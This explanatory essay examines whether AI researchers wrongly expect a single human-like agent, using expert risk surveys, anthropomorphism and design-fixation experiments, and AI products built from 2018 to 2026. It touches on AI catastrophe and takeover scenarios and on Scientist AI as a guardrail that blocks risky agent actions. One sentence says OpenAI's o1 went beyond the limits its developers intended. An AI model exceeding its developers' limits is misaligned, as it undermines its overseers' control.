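The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while most people gave at least three of them a probability of 10% or less. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

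As a group, these specialists in AI risk did not treat the single agent as the main danger. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined probability of 50%. The remaining 50% covered war, misuse and other scenarios, several of which could happen even if every AI were a tool rather than an agent.

Clarke and colleagues asked only about worlds in which a catastrophe had happened, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought a single agent was. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that advanced AI will be a single agent, and thinks such an agent would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. She gives the other 20% to a world of many agents, where she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. Each possibility contributes 4 percentage points of risk (0.8 × 0.05 and 0.2 × 0.2), so she would consider them equally likely causes of a catastrophe, even though she expects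 a single agent. The first scenario also requires the AI to become powerful quickly, and respondents may have given it a low probability for that reason alone.

Clarke and colleagues provide some evidence that forecasters had given too much attention to the single agent. They note that the first scenario had received "far more scrutiny than the others", although respondents considered it about as likely as the rest. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the first scenario since they began working in the field.

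This pattern is consistent with researchers having expected a single agent too strongly at first and gradually corrected themselves. But there is a simpler explanation that also fits: Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the first detailed scenarios, and others needed time to think of more. Clarke and colleagues suggest that respondents may have lowered the figure because they came to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. In the online discussion, Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the results only as signposts, partly because the scenarios overlap.

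### What researchers think AGI will require

AAAI's survey has the largest sample of the three, but its questions are less directly related to the dispute. A little over half of the respondents chose to answer questions about reasoning. Of these, 88.6% considered it valuable or essential for researchers to focus on human-level reasoning, and 92.4% thought the same of reasoning in particular domains. They did not put general, human-like ability ahead of specialised skill. "Human-level" also describes a system's performance, so even strong support for it would not show that respondents wanted a machine organised like a person.

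According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% of AAAI's respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Field similarly found that only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce it. Someone might doubt language models because she thinks intelligence requires goals and they only predict text, or equally because they make errors in logic, which has nothing to do with agency. The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and some respondents may have changed their minds as models improved.

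Respondents to the AAAI survey were also less committed to building AGI than the public debate might suggest. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Many of them may never have had to decide whether they expect AGI to be an agent.

### Reasons that nobody has collected systematically

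To test for bias, a survey would have to ask people why they expect agents as well as whether they do. None of the questions that Field describes asks for reasons, and Clarke and colleagues asked for probabilities but not reasons. When Field invited comments on the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered that intelligence and autonomy are independent and that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. This person had clearly considered the human template and rejected it, but we can't tell from a voluntary comment how many others had.

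Interviews may be a better source. In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presenting them with standard arguments about the dangers of AI and asking for their views. Field used 42 of these interviews to collect common objections, which became the statements in the survey. Someone could go back to the interviews and record whether researchers mention, for example, customers, training methods or human minds when they explain why AI will or won't have goals, and whether they speak of one system or several before the interviewer suggests either.

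Even then, interviewees can't report an assumption they haven't noticed, any more than the authors of papers can.

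## Experiments on how people and experts imagine minds and designs

Experimenters can uncover people's unnoticed assumptions by changing what those people see or read and comparing what they do next. If the human example biases AI researchers, they probably see agents too readily, keep doing so despite their training, and copy familiar examples when they try to invent something new. Psychologists and design researchers have tested each of these habits, but mostly on students and experts outside AI.

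### Seeing agents

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. Nearly all the others described people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises their accounts as scenes of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

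The students may not have been mistaken to describe the shapes this way. Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements to look like a story, and "the big triangle chases the small one" is shorter and more useful than a list of positions. Students could write that without believing that a triangle wants anything. The experiment shows that people need very little evidence to describe something as pursuing a goal, but it doesn't show that they will expect it to have one.

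Freire and colleagues' review includes an evolutionary explanation by Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion. He argues that we detect agents too often because missing a real one used to be much more harmful than a false alarm. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of energy by running from a rustling bush and 1,000 by ignoring a predator. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000, so an animal that flees from 500 harmless bushes for every real predator still loses less than if it never ran.

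This reasoning justifies running, but it doesn't justify believing that there is a predator. Someone who works on AI catastrophes might likewise prepare for a goal-pursuing system that she considers unlikely, because it would do so much damage. She becomes biased only if preparing for it leads her to think it more likely than her evidence suggests.

### Being polite to a computer

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed experiments in which experienced computer users applied social rules to computers. In one, a computer tutored people, who then rated its performance. They rated it higher when they answered on that computer than on a different one or on paper, much as people soften their criticism when a teacher asks for it in person.

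The users insisted they would never treat a computer like a person. Nass and Moon believed them, so they rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation. They called the behaviour mindless, meaning people applied a social habit without considering whether it made sense. If AI researchers do something similar, asking them what they believe about machines won't reveal it.

The habit may also wear off. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023 and found that people were no longer polite to desktop computers. She suggests that the effect may be limited to new technology. AI researchers know computers far better than users in the 1990s did, but they may still be prone to the effect because they work with the newest technology.

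### When people anthropomorphise

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three things determine how much people anthropomorphise something: how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind compared with knowledge about the thing itself, how much people need to explain or predict its behaviour, and how much they want company.

The theory makes conflicting predictions about AI researchers. They know a lot about how their systems work, which should make them less inclined to think of the systems in human terms. But they also have a strong need to predict what the systems will do, and their technical knowledge often doesn't help. An engineer can list every operation in a language model and still be unable to predict how it will answer a question. Waytz and his co-authors later found that people were more likely to attribute a mind to their computer if it often malfunctioned,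 which suggests that unpredictability matters even with familiar machines.

Freire and colleagues add that people may respond to a computer program as if it had a mind even when they know they are talking to a program, and that experts also use words that imply intentions. But, as agent researchers argued in the 1990s, such words can be a convenient way to predict what a complicated program will do.

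Culture affects these judgments too. In research by Spatola and colleagues, described in the same review, people judged scenes of humans interacting with robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (beliefs that objects or natural phenomena have a spirit) were more inclined to attribute thought, but not emotion, to the robots. Among Western participants, stronger animistic beliefs were associated with attributing emotion but not thought. AI researchers come from both regions, so they may not all project the same human traits onto machines.

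### Whether scientific training helps

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested whether scientists see purposes where there are none. They asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false. Some explanations, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe," were false because they gave nature a purpose. Some scientists had to answer quickly, while others had no time limit.

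The hurried scientists accepted more of the false explanations. They remained accurate on the control statements, so haste had not just made them careless. Scientists accepted fewer false explanations overall than undergraduates or other people their age, but a second study found no difference between scientists and humanities scholars. Long education seems to reduce the tendency, but specialising in science doesn't seem to reduce it further.

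This is the best evidence that technical training leaves such habits in place, but an AI researcher differs from a hurried physicist in two ways. She usually has months to choose a design, which is more like the condition in which the scientists did better. She also works with machines, which do have purposes because someone built them for a reason. "The thermostat turns on the heating in order to warm the room" is a good explanation. The habit may therefore help people reason about thermostats even though it misleads them about trees, but they would be wrong to assume that a machine has purposes beyond the ones its makers gave it.

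*The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, a 2018 review, accepts that stories about agents may satisfy some scientists too easily, but warns against assuming that expert reasoning about evolution routinely has this fault.

### Imagining alien animals

Thomas Ward (1994) asked people to imagine and draw animals from a planet very different from Earth. Most of the animals had sense organs, limbs and symmetrical bodies. The pattern is so common that *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, a study of Russian and Emirati participants, measured originality partly by how far a drawing departed from symmetry, two eyes and four limbs.

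Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, told some people to make their imagined animals as wildly different from Earth animals as they could. These people changed the number of eyes and legs more than a control group did, but they were just as likely to draw symmetrical animals with the usual kinds of senses and limbs. Another group was asked to describe things that might live on another planet, with no mention of animals. This group was significantly more likely to leave out the usual senses and limbs, though 75% still gave their creatures standard senses.

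The wording of the task therefore matters, possibly more than an instruction to be original. A researcher who sets out to find a way of discovering drugs may consider a wider range of designs than one who sets out to design an artificial scientist, because the second has already chosen an individual with a job. But the 75% figure suggests that many people will return to the familiar pattern even when the task doesn't require it.

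Giving an imagined alien the features of Earth animals isn't necessarily a failure of imagination. Light carries information on any planet with a sun, so a biologist could have a good reason to give an alien eyes. Ward's experiments can't distinguish someone who copied Earth animals from someone who worked out that eyes would be useful. Similarly, when a researcher gives her AI goals, it is hard to tell whether she copied humans or worked out that goals would be useful.

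### Copying a flawed design

An example with obvious faults makes it easier to tell copying from good reasoning. David Jansson and Steven Smith (1991) gave engineering students design problems, such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed half of them a sample design. The sample cup had a straw and a mouthpiece, although the instructions prohibited both. Students who saw a sample reproduced its features, including the faults, more often than the others did. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation.

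*Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) reports that the effect appeared in all four of the original problems and among experienced designers. There were apparently only 13 professional engineers, according to *Design fixation* (导图社区, 2023), an anonymous outline of the paper.

*Fixation Effects* (Purcell, Williams and colleagues, 1993) reports that earlier attempts to reproduce the result had largely failed. Its own experiment produced clear fixation when the designers came from the same discipline as in the original study and saw the same example. Designers from other disciplines were unaffected, and a different example affected nobody. Purcell and colleagues suggest that people may copy an example when it uses principles from their own field.

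Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, found fixation on examples among 89 undergraduates who weren't designers. Later research hasn't made the role of training much clearer. A conference poster by Chrysikou, Kelly and colleagues (2025), *Neural Differences in Categorization Learning Can Predict Fixation to Examples*, describes mechanical engineers as frequently fixated and product designers as less susceptible. AI researchers could resemble either group.

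The experiment closest to the bias argument tested people who teach and study design. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues gave 31 academics, most of them faculty members, 45 minutes to invent devices for shelling peanuts in places without electricity. Nine received only the problem. Twelve also saw a poor example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but didn't separate them from the nuts. The other ten saw the same press with material meant to counteract its influence, including a list of energy sources and useful analogies.

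The 12 who saw only the press had fewer ideas than those who saw no example, reused more of its features, and proposed petrol engines more often. The additional material reduced the copying but didn't eliminate it. The participants only partly noticed the example's influence, and Linsey and colleagues conclude that even people who teach design don't know when a poor example is influencing them. The groups were small, and some features of the press were sensible, so not every reused feature was a mistake.

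### What fixation measures

Many of these experiments count ideas, and the count can fall even when people's imagination hasn't narrowed. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that examples often include solutions that people would have thought of anyway. Suppose one engineer lists five sources of power, including a petrol engine. Another thinks of the same five but scores only four, because she leaves out the petrol engine that her example already has.

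In an earlier experiment, the Helsinki researchers gave half of their participants the examples at the start and the other half after 20 minutes. Those who saw them at the start came up with fewer kinds of solution, as this explanation predicts. Perttula and Liikkanen also note that designers may reuse part of an example on purpose, because it works and lets them move on to the rest of the problem. An AI researcher who borrows memory or planning from humans may be doing the same.

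A detailed example can also lower the number of ideas people record. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) reanalysed three experiments in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*. In one, 55 first-year engineering students had ten minutes to think of ways to avoid buying a series of bicycles as a person grows, and 27 saw an annotated sketch of an adjustable bicycle. In two of the three experiments, people without an example produced more ideas but described more of them in words alone, while those who saw an example drew theirs in more detail. Drawing takes time, so they may have recorded fewer ideas without having thought of fewer. Copied faults are better evidence of fixation than a low count because the time spent drawing doesn't explain them.

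Warning people about design fixation sometimes reduces it. Jansson and Smith's participants copied faults that the instructions ruled out, but in Chrysikou and Weisberg's experiment, telling people to avoid the faults eliminated fixation. Their later paper, *Following the wrong footsteps*, found that such instructions at least reduced it. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues tested 12 teams of master's students and found that teams copied fewer features after learning about fixation. If AI researchers are fixated on the human example, critics such as Drexler may already have weakened the effect by describing it.

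AI researchers also work under very different conditions from the participants in these experiments, who get one example and less than an hour. Researchers work for years and know many systems that aren't like people, including search engines and programs that predict protein structures. Perttula and Liikkanen report that people tend to produce common ideas first and more unusual ones later, so a field that has worked on a problem for decades has had time to get past its first idea. And if researchers copy the examples they see most, they may now be copying recent AI models more than human minds.

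### Denying what is there

People can also make the opposite mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to see human-like traits in other animals, or animal-like traits in ourselves. He argued that when closely related species behave the same way, the simplest explanation is usually that their mental processes are similar.

Elephants, for instance, failed early tests of whether they could recognise themselves in a mirror because the tests were suited to apes. Researchers had used mirrors much smaller than an elephant and placed them outside the enclosure, then wrongly concluded that elephants lacked the ability. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss put an elephant-sized mirror within reach of three elephants at the Bronx Zoo. One of them repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror.

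The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe similar mistakes about language models in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when something else about the test made it fail. For example, Andrew Lampinen re-examined a comparison in which people had handled complicated nested sentences better than language models. Only the people had received training on the task. After Lampinen gave a large model a few examples, it did at least as well as the people.

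The other mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe is dismissing a model's success because the model doesn't work the way a person does. For example, someone might accept that a program always adds correctly but deny that it can add, because it doesn't carry digits as schoolchildren do. Korteling and colleagues describe a related habit of responding to progress in AI by redefining real intelligence as whatever only humans can still do.

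De Waal's argument from shared ancestry doesn't apply to AI, although a language model does inherit something from humans through the writing it is trained on. But the warning about unfair tests does apply. Someone who expects every agent to resemble a person may not notice when a pool of separate systems, with no single mind or lasting memory, begins to pursue a goal. The human example can therefore bias researchers toward expecting too few agents as well as too many.

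Suppose an experimenter writes 100 small programs. Half are agents, meaning that they steer toward some outcome, and half are not. Half of each kind chat in the first person. A researcher who judges only by whether a program chats this way will call 50 programs agents, which is the right total, but she will be wrong about half of the programs. So an accurate estimate of the total doesn't rule out bias, and a good experiment has to compare each judgment with a known answer.

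### A direct test

None of these experiments asked AI researchers to choose a design for general AI. A direct test could combine Ward's open-ended task with a set of forbidden features, like the straw and mouthpiece in the coffee-cup problem. The experimenter would randomly assign AI researchers to five groups. Four would each read a page about how something works, and the fifth would read nothing.

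| | Pursues goals | Pursues no goals |
|---|---|---|
| Single thing | A human scientist | A tide-predicting machine |
| Many parts | An ant colony | A network of weather stations |

Each researcher would then outline a system for discovering drugs. The instructions would require that the system stop after each task and that chemists be able to replace any part without rebuilding the rest. An outline would break the first rule if it gave the system a lasting goal, and the second if it relied on a single undivided system. Judges who don't know what each researcher read would count each kind of violation separately.

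Finally, the researchers would see figures for each option's cost, safety and number of good molecules found per month, and then choose between the artificial scientist and the pool. In some versions the two would perform equally well, and in others the pool would do better.

| Comparison | Prediction if the human example biases researchers | Prediction if only engineering reasons matter |
|---|---|---|
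| Human scientist and ant colony | More undivided systems after reading about the scientist | No difference |
| Human scientist and tide-predicting machine | More lasting goals after reading about the scientist | No difference |
| Artificial scientist and a better-performing pool | Many still choose the artificial scientist | Most choose the pool |

The ant colony also helps to separate two versions of Drexler's argument. If people who read about ants add lasting goals as often as people who read about the scientist, the bias comes from living creatures in general, as he argues in his later essay. If only the scientist has this effect, it comes from the human example.

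The experiment would need many participants. Suppose 60% of researchers who read about something with goals give their system a lasting goal, compared with 50% of those who read about something without goals. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the experimenter would need about 385 people on each side, or 770 across the four reading groups. By comparison, Field's survey of AI experts had 111 respondents. Asking each person for several outlines would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than if the answers were independent.

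A difference between the reading groups would be strong evidence that the human example can influence designs, at least those on paper. A lack of difference would be harder to interpret, because AI researchers already know what people are like. One more page about a person may change nothing, even if the human example has influenced them all their lives. The choice between finished designs avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the reading. But a researcher might pick the artificial scientist over a better-performing pool because she doubts the figures or expects the artificial scientist to cope better with surprises.

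To check whether she is right, the experimenter could pay teams to build small working versions. Each team would first say whether it would prefer to build an artificial scientist or a pool, and how many good molecules it expects each design to find. The experimenter would then randomly assign each team one of the two designs to build. If most teams expected the artificial scientist to find more good molecules but the pools found more, the teams overestimated agents. If the teams that had read about a human scientist overestimated agents most, the human example was at least part of the reason.

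## What was built between 2018 and 2026

Nobody has run an experiment like this on AI researchers, but what AI companies chose to build over the past eight years is a rough natural test. If the human example biases developers, they should have built single agents even for work that non-agent designs did just as well or that groups of agents did better. If they build agents because agents are useful, they should have built a mixture of single agents, groups and non-agent designs, using each for the work it suited.

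Both explanations predict that developers will build agents where agents are the best design, so we learn little from those cases about which explanation is right. We learn more from cases where developers could see that another design worked as well or better.

### From games to text

In 2018, several of the best-known attempts at general AI were agents that played games. OpenAI was training OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that complex video games begin to capture the messiness of the real world, and it hoped a system that mastered one would be general enough to be useful outside games. In giving this reason, OpenAI assumed that general ability would come from an agent, but it didn't refer to human minds.

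OpenAI Five also consisted of multiple agents. Five neural networks each controlled one character, with no communication channel between them. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much each network's reward depended on the team's average. At a team spirit of 0.3, a network that earned 10 points while the team averaged 4 would receive 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4, or 8.2. At a team spirit of 1, all five received the team's average, so they shared one goal and in that sense had become one agent.

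In the same period, DeepMind built an agent, AlphaStar, to win at the strategy game StarCraft II. For protein structures, where it had measurements to learn from, it built AlphaFold, which only made predictions. The usefulness explanation predicts both choices.

In February 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model that learned only to predict text. Alec Radford and his co-authors wrote that they wanted to move from narrow experts to systems that could do many tasks without a specially labelled dataset for each. In the GPT-3 paper a year later, Tom Brown and his co-authors added that people can often do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples. They used the human example as a standard of performance and as a reason to build something other than an agent. GPT-3 had no goals of its own and kept no memory from one text to the next.

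OpenAI also disbanded its robotics team, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said in 2021 that the company could make faster progress in fields with plenty of data. Researchers who had worked on agents turned to text prediction within a few years, once it gave better results. This shift would be hard to explain if they had a strong bias toward agents. A weaker bias might have delayed them, but we don't know how soon unbiased researchers would have switched.

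### From text to assistants

A model that only predicts text is awkward to use because it may continue a question with more questions, as a list on a web page would. Long Ouyang and his colleagues at OpenAI said they built InstructGPT in 2022 because predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They paid people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then used reinforcement learning to make highly ranked answers more likely. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and this large practical gain is reason enough for the change.

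When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said the dialogue format let the model answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes. Developers also gave their assistants personalities, which neither benefit requires. In 2021, Amanda Askell and her colleagues at Anthropic had shown that a text predictor would act as an assistant if the user's question followed invented conversations in which a polite AI helped a person. They wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, partly to study how to make AI behave as people intend.

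Anthropic later gave another reason for training a character into its model Claude, saying that a model's traits affect how it reacts to new and difficult situations. The human template is more visible here than at any other step, because the assistant has one name and a stable temperament across millions of separate conversations. But giving the assistant a character was a deliberate choice, and the early assistants still stopped once they had answered. Developers made language models look more like individuals before they trained them to pursue goals over long tasks.

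### From assistants to agents

Shunyu Yao and his colleagues at Princeton and Google took an early step toward tool-using agents in 2022 with ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions, such as looking something up. They took the idea from humans. They wrote that people combine action with inner speech, and gave the example of a cook who has no salt and decides to use soy sauce instead. But they relied on tests, not on the human example, to show that the method worked. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher in a household game, and 10 points higher in a simulated online shop, than that of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

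Companies gave mostly commercial reasons for selling agents. In 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It said it was teaching the model general computer skills, instead of making a separate tool for each task, so that Claude could use software designed for people. In 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent trained with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. The company said the agent could do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours.

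In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training agents to use a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does. It didn't produce a general computer user, and OpenAI returned to the idea in 2025 with Operator, which relied on a language model. OpenAI's persistence through years of failure could reflect a bias toward the human example, but it could also reflect demand. Customers wanted computer work done in both years, though agents couldn't do much of it until 2025.

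Companies also advised against agents in some cases. In *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide for developers, Anthropic distinguished agents, in which the model decides what to do next, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance. It recommended the simplest design that works, which might mean building neither. Anthropic sells access to agents and had little to gain from this advice unless it was true, so the advice is some evidence that developers consider whether an agent is worth using.

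Writers who review the field are sometimes less careful. Haque, Ridoy and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agentic AI*, describe each generation of AI as a response to the limitations of the one before. They list making things up and lacking agency among the limitations of generative AI. Unlike making things up, which is a fault in any system meant to be accurate, a lack of agency is a fault only if someone needs the system to act. They also call the ambition to build machines with human-like cognition the "core driving force" of AI research, and claim that only agentic AI offers an expedient way to achieve it. This is close to the reasoning that critics of the template describe, but it comes from reviewers, not the people who built the systems.

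### One agent or many

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) reported that most research on language-model agents involved only a few agents, and that very few researchers had tried to increase the number. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal research and engineering platform. These agents may have been doing separate jobs for different employees, so the figure doesn't show that they worked together.

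Developers could have found many-agent designs in the literature much earlier. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) notes that in 1996 a standards body began issuing rules for how agents should communicate. He complains that current developers overlook decades of such research and risk reinventing it.

The best-known commercial example is the system in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). One Claude agent plans a search and hands parts of it to others, which work at the same time. According to the ByteByteGo newsletter article *How Anthropic built a multi-agent research system*, the system did 90% better than a single agent but used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic estimated that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, so the system used nearly 4 times as many as a single agent.

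The 90% figure comes from Anthropic's own internal test, and the extra tokens may explain much of it. Wu (2025), in *Learnings from Building Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes from Anthropic's account that multi-agent systems work because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. A single agent with four times the token budget might have closed part of the gap. Still, the account persuaded at least one sceptic, Willison (2025), who writes in *Anthropic*, a post on his blog, that he had previously seen little reason to run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt to a strong model usually did the job.

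Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a fairer comparison. They gave single agents and groups the same tools and instructions and matched the total number of steps they could take. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026. The groups came in four kinds:

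- Independent agents work alone, and another agent joins their answers together without checking them.
- Centralized agents take their tasks from a coordinator, which reviews the results.
- Decentralized agents debate until they agree.
- Hybrid groups have a coordinator and also let members talk to each other.

The table lists each kind of task, the average success rate of a single agent, and how much the best and worst kinds of group changed that rate. The changes are relative, so the rise in finance from 35% to 63% counts as an 81% increase.

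| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of group was −0.3%, but the main result is that groups help when a task divides into parts that agents can do at the same time. In finance, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. In Minecraft, a single agent built a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and making the wall. A centralized group gave one agent the recipe, had a second check supplies that every agent could already see, and left the only necessary work to a third.

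Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that groups needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain. The office tasks were a partial exception, since a single agent succeeded on 63% of them and the best group still did better. If this pattern holds, better models will make single agents the sensible choice for more of today's tasks, although developers will also attempt harder ones.

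Some of the differences are too small to matter. For software and command-line work, each combination of model and design attempted only 20 problems. The 2% loss in software amounts to fewer than two of the 160 problems that eight models attempted.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit in web development. Each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. In larger groups, the extra tokens used for coordination outweighed the savings. The best group size for quality could be different.

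Anthropic's approach is consistent with these results. It used a group of agents for wide searches, which divide easily, and warned that most coding involves fewer tasks that agents can do in parallel. It also drew on the human example, arguing that societies have become far more capable through collective intelligence and coordination. The human example can therefore encourage a company to build many agents, as it encouraged the social critics of the template.

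All the members of these groups were agents, so the comparison doesn't test goal pursuit. Kim, Gu and colleagues chose tasks for which a system that acts and reacts does substantially better than one that answers in a single pass. The tasks show that agents are useful for some work, but not how much of the work customers want is like this. The researchers add that a better model may one day solve some of these tasks in a single pass, in which case agents would have been partly a way around the weaknesses of earlier models.

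### Debate inside one model

A single model can also imitate a group, according to research cited by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base model, on 8,262 problems. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, they found that R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift between perspectives.

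To test whether this helped, they altered a smaller model that had learned from R1. They strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

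The effect of this one pattern is impressive, but the evidence that conversational patterns in general improve accuracy is weaker. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a randomly chosen non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its work more often, which people can do without imagining a second person.

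Kim, Lai and colleagues used another language model to count the voices in each piece of reasoning. They tested it on transcripts of real debates, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether the model would count one person's second thoughts as an argument between several people. The voices in each piece of reasoning also all come from one model, even if they are distinct.

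### Drexler's five assumptions in late 2026

In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler listed five assumptions about advanced AI that he thought people had borrowed from biology. The systems of late 2026 fit some of these assumptions better than others.

1. *It exists as an individual.* This is partly true. Users deal with one named assistant, but Anthropic's research feature consists of several agents behind one name. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, an essay that Drexler published in November 2025, describes systems that combine several models so fluidly that it becomes unclear what counts as one system. However, the members of such systems are often copies of a general model, not the narrow specialists he had expected.

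2. *It learns from its own experience.* This is mostly false. In the formal description that Kim, Gu and colleagues give, an agent adds each action and result to a running history, and loses part of it when it becomes too long. The language model that chooses the actions stays the same. Its lasting knowledge comes from training on pooled data, though developers can let an agent save notes for later tasks.

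3. *It develops by modifying itself.* This is false of individual systems. In the training experiments that Kim, Lai and colleagues ran, people chose the reward and an algorithm adjusted the model, which then developed conversational habits that nobody had specified. AI does increasingly help to build AI, as the agents on Anthropic's research platform presumably do. Drexler had predicted this in 2019, arguing that automated research could keep improving AI without any system rewriting itself.

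4. *It exists continuously.* This is false by default but true of some systems. The essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* describes agents that split into copies, divide up a task and recombine the results, which no animal can do. It also mentions OpenClaw, open-source software for building agents that persist on a computer. Drexler called continuity optional, and some developers have chosen it.

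5. *It pursues goals in the world.* This is mostly true while a task lasts. The agents that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested repaired real software and carried out office work, and adjusted what they did as results came in. Drexler contrasted pursuing goals with performing specific tasks, but an agent that works on a software fault until it has fixed it does both. People still set most tasks, although OpenAI's o1 had already shown that a system can go beyond the limits its developers intended.

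Forecasters who relied on the human template were therefore more accurate about goal pursuit than about individuality. They were least accurate about how AI would gain its abilities, and the second and third assumptions are still wrong about this. Correctly predicting goal pursuit doesn't show that they had good reasons to expect it.

### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a capable system without goals is Scientist AI, a 2025 design by Bengio and his colleagues that would answer questions with probabilities but not act. They suggest it could help human scientists and also serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. For example, if the limit was 1 in 1,000 and an agent was about to run a reaction with an estimated 1 in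 200 chance of an explosion, Scientist AI would block it.

In this role, Scientist AI would be part of a larger system that does pursue a goal. Companies might then adopt the design widely and still sell agents, so counting products could understate its success.

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit organisation with about $30 million in funding, to develop the idea. As of late 2026, the design is still at the research stage and none of the leading general-purpose models follows it, so we can't say whether it would do the artificial scientist's work as well as an agent would. If an early version performs worse than commercial agents, the cause may be its lack of goals or its budget, which is tiny by the industry's standards.

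### Why the record can't separate bias from demand

Several parts of the record fit well with the explanation that developers chose designs for their usefulness. Developers turned from game-playing agents to text prediction when prediction worked better, kept using predictors for proteins, and added agents when language models became good enough to act. They also used groups of agents for work that divides easily. These choices suggest that any bias toward single, goal-pursuing agents was not strong enough to override results.

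A weaker bias toward the human example could have produced the systems built in this period. Most of the jobs customers want done were designed for individual people, so a company that follows demand will often build the same product as a company that copies the human template. Their public explanations won't distinguish them either, because both will tell customers how much time the product saves.

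A design's performance depends on what developers worked on earlier, so it isn't an independent check of bias. In a hypothetical laboratory that has spent $10 million each on the artificial scientist and the pool of separate systems, both solve 30% of the laboratory's problems, and each doubling of the total spent on a design adds 5 percentage points. The managers then raise the total for the artificial scientist to $80 million because it seems the natural way to do science, and spend nothing more on the pool. After these three doublings, the artificial scientist solves 45% of the problems and the pool still solves 30%. An engineer who compares them will rightly choose the artificial scientist, and will find no sign of bias in her own decision.

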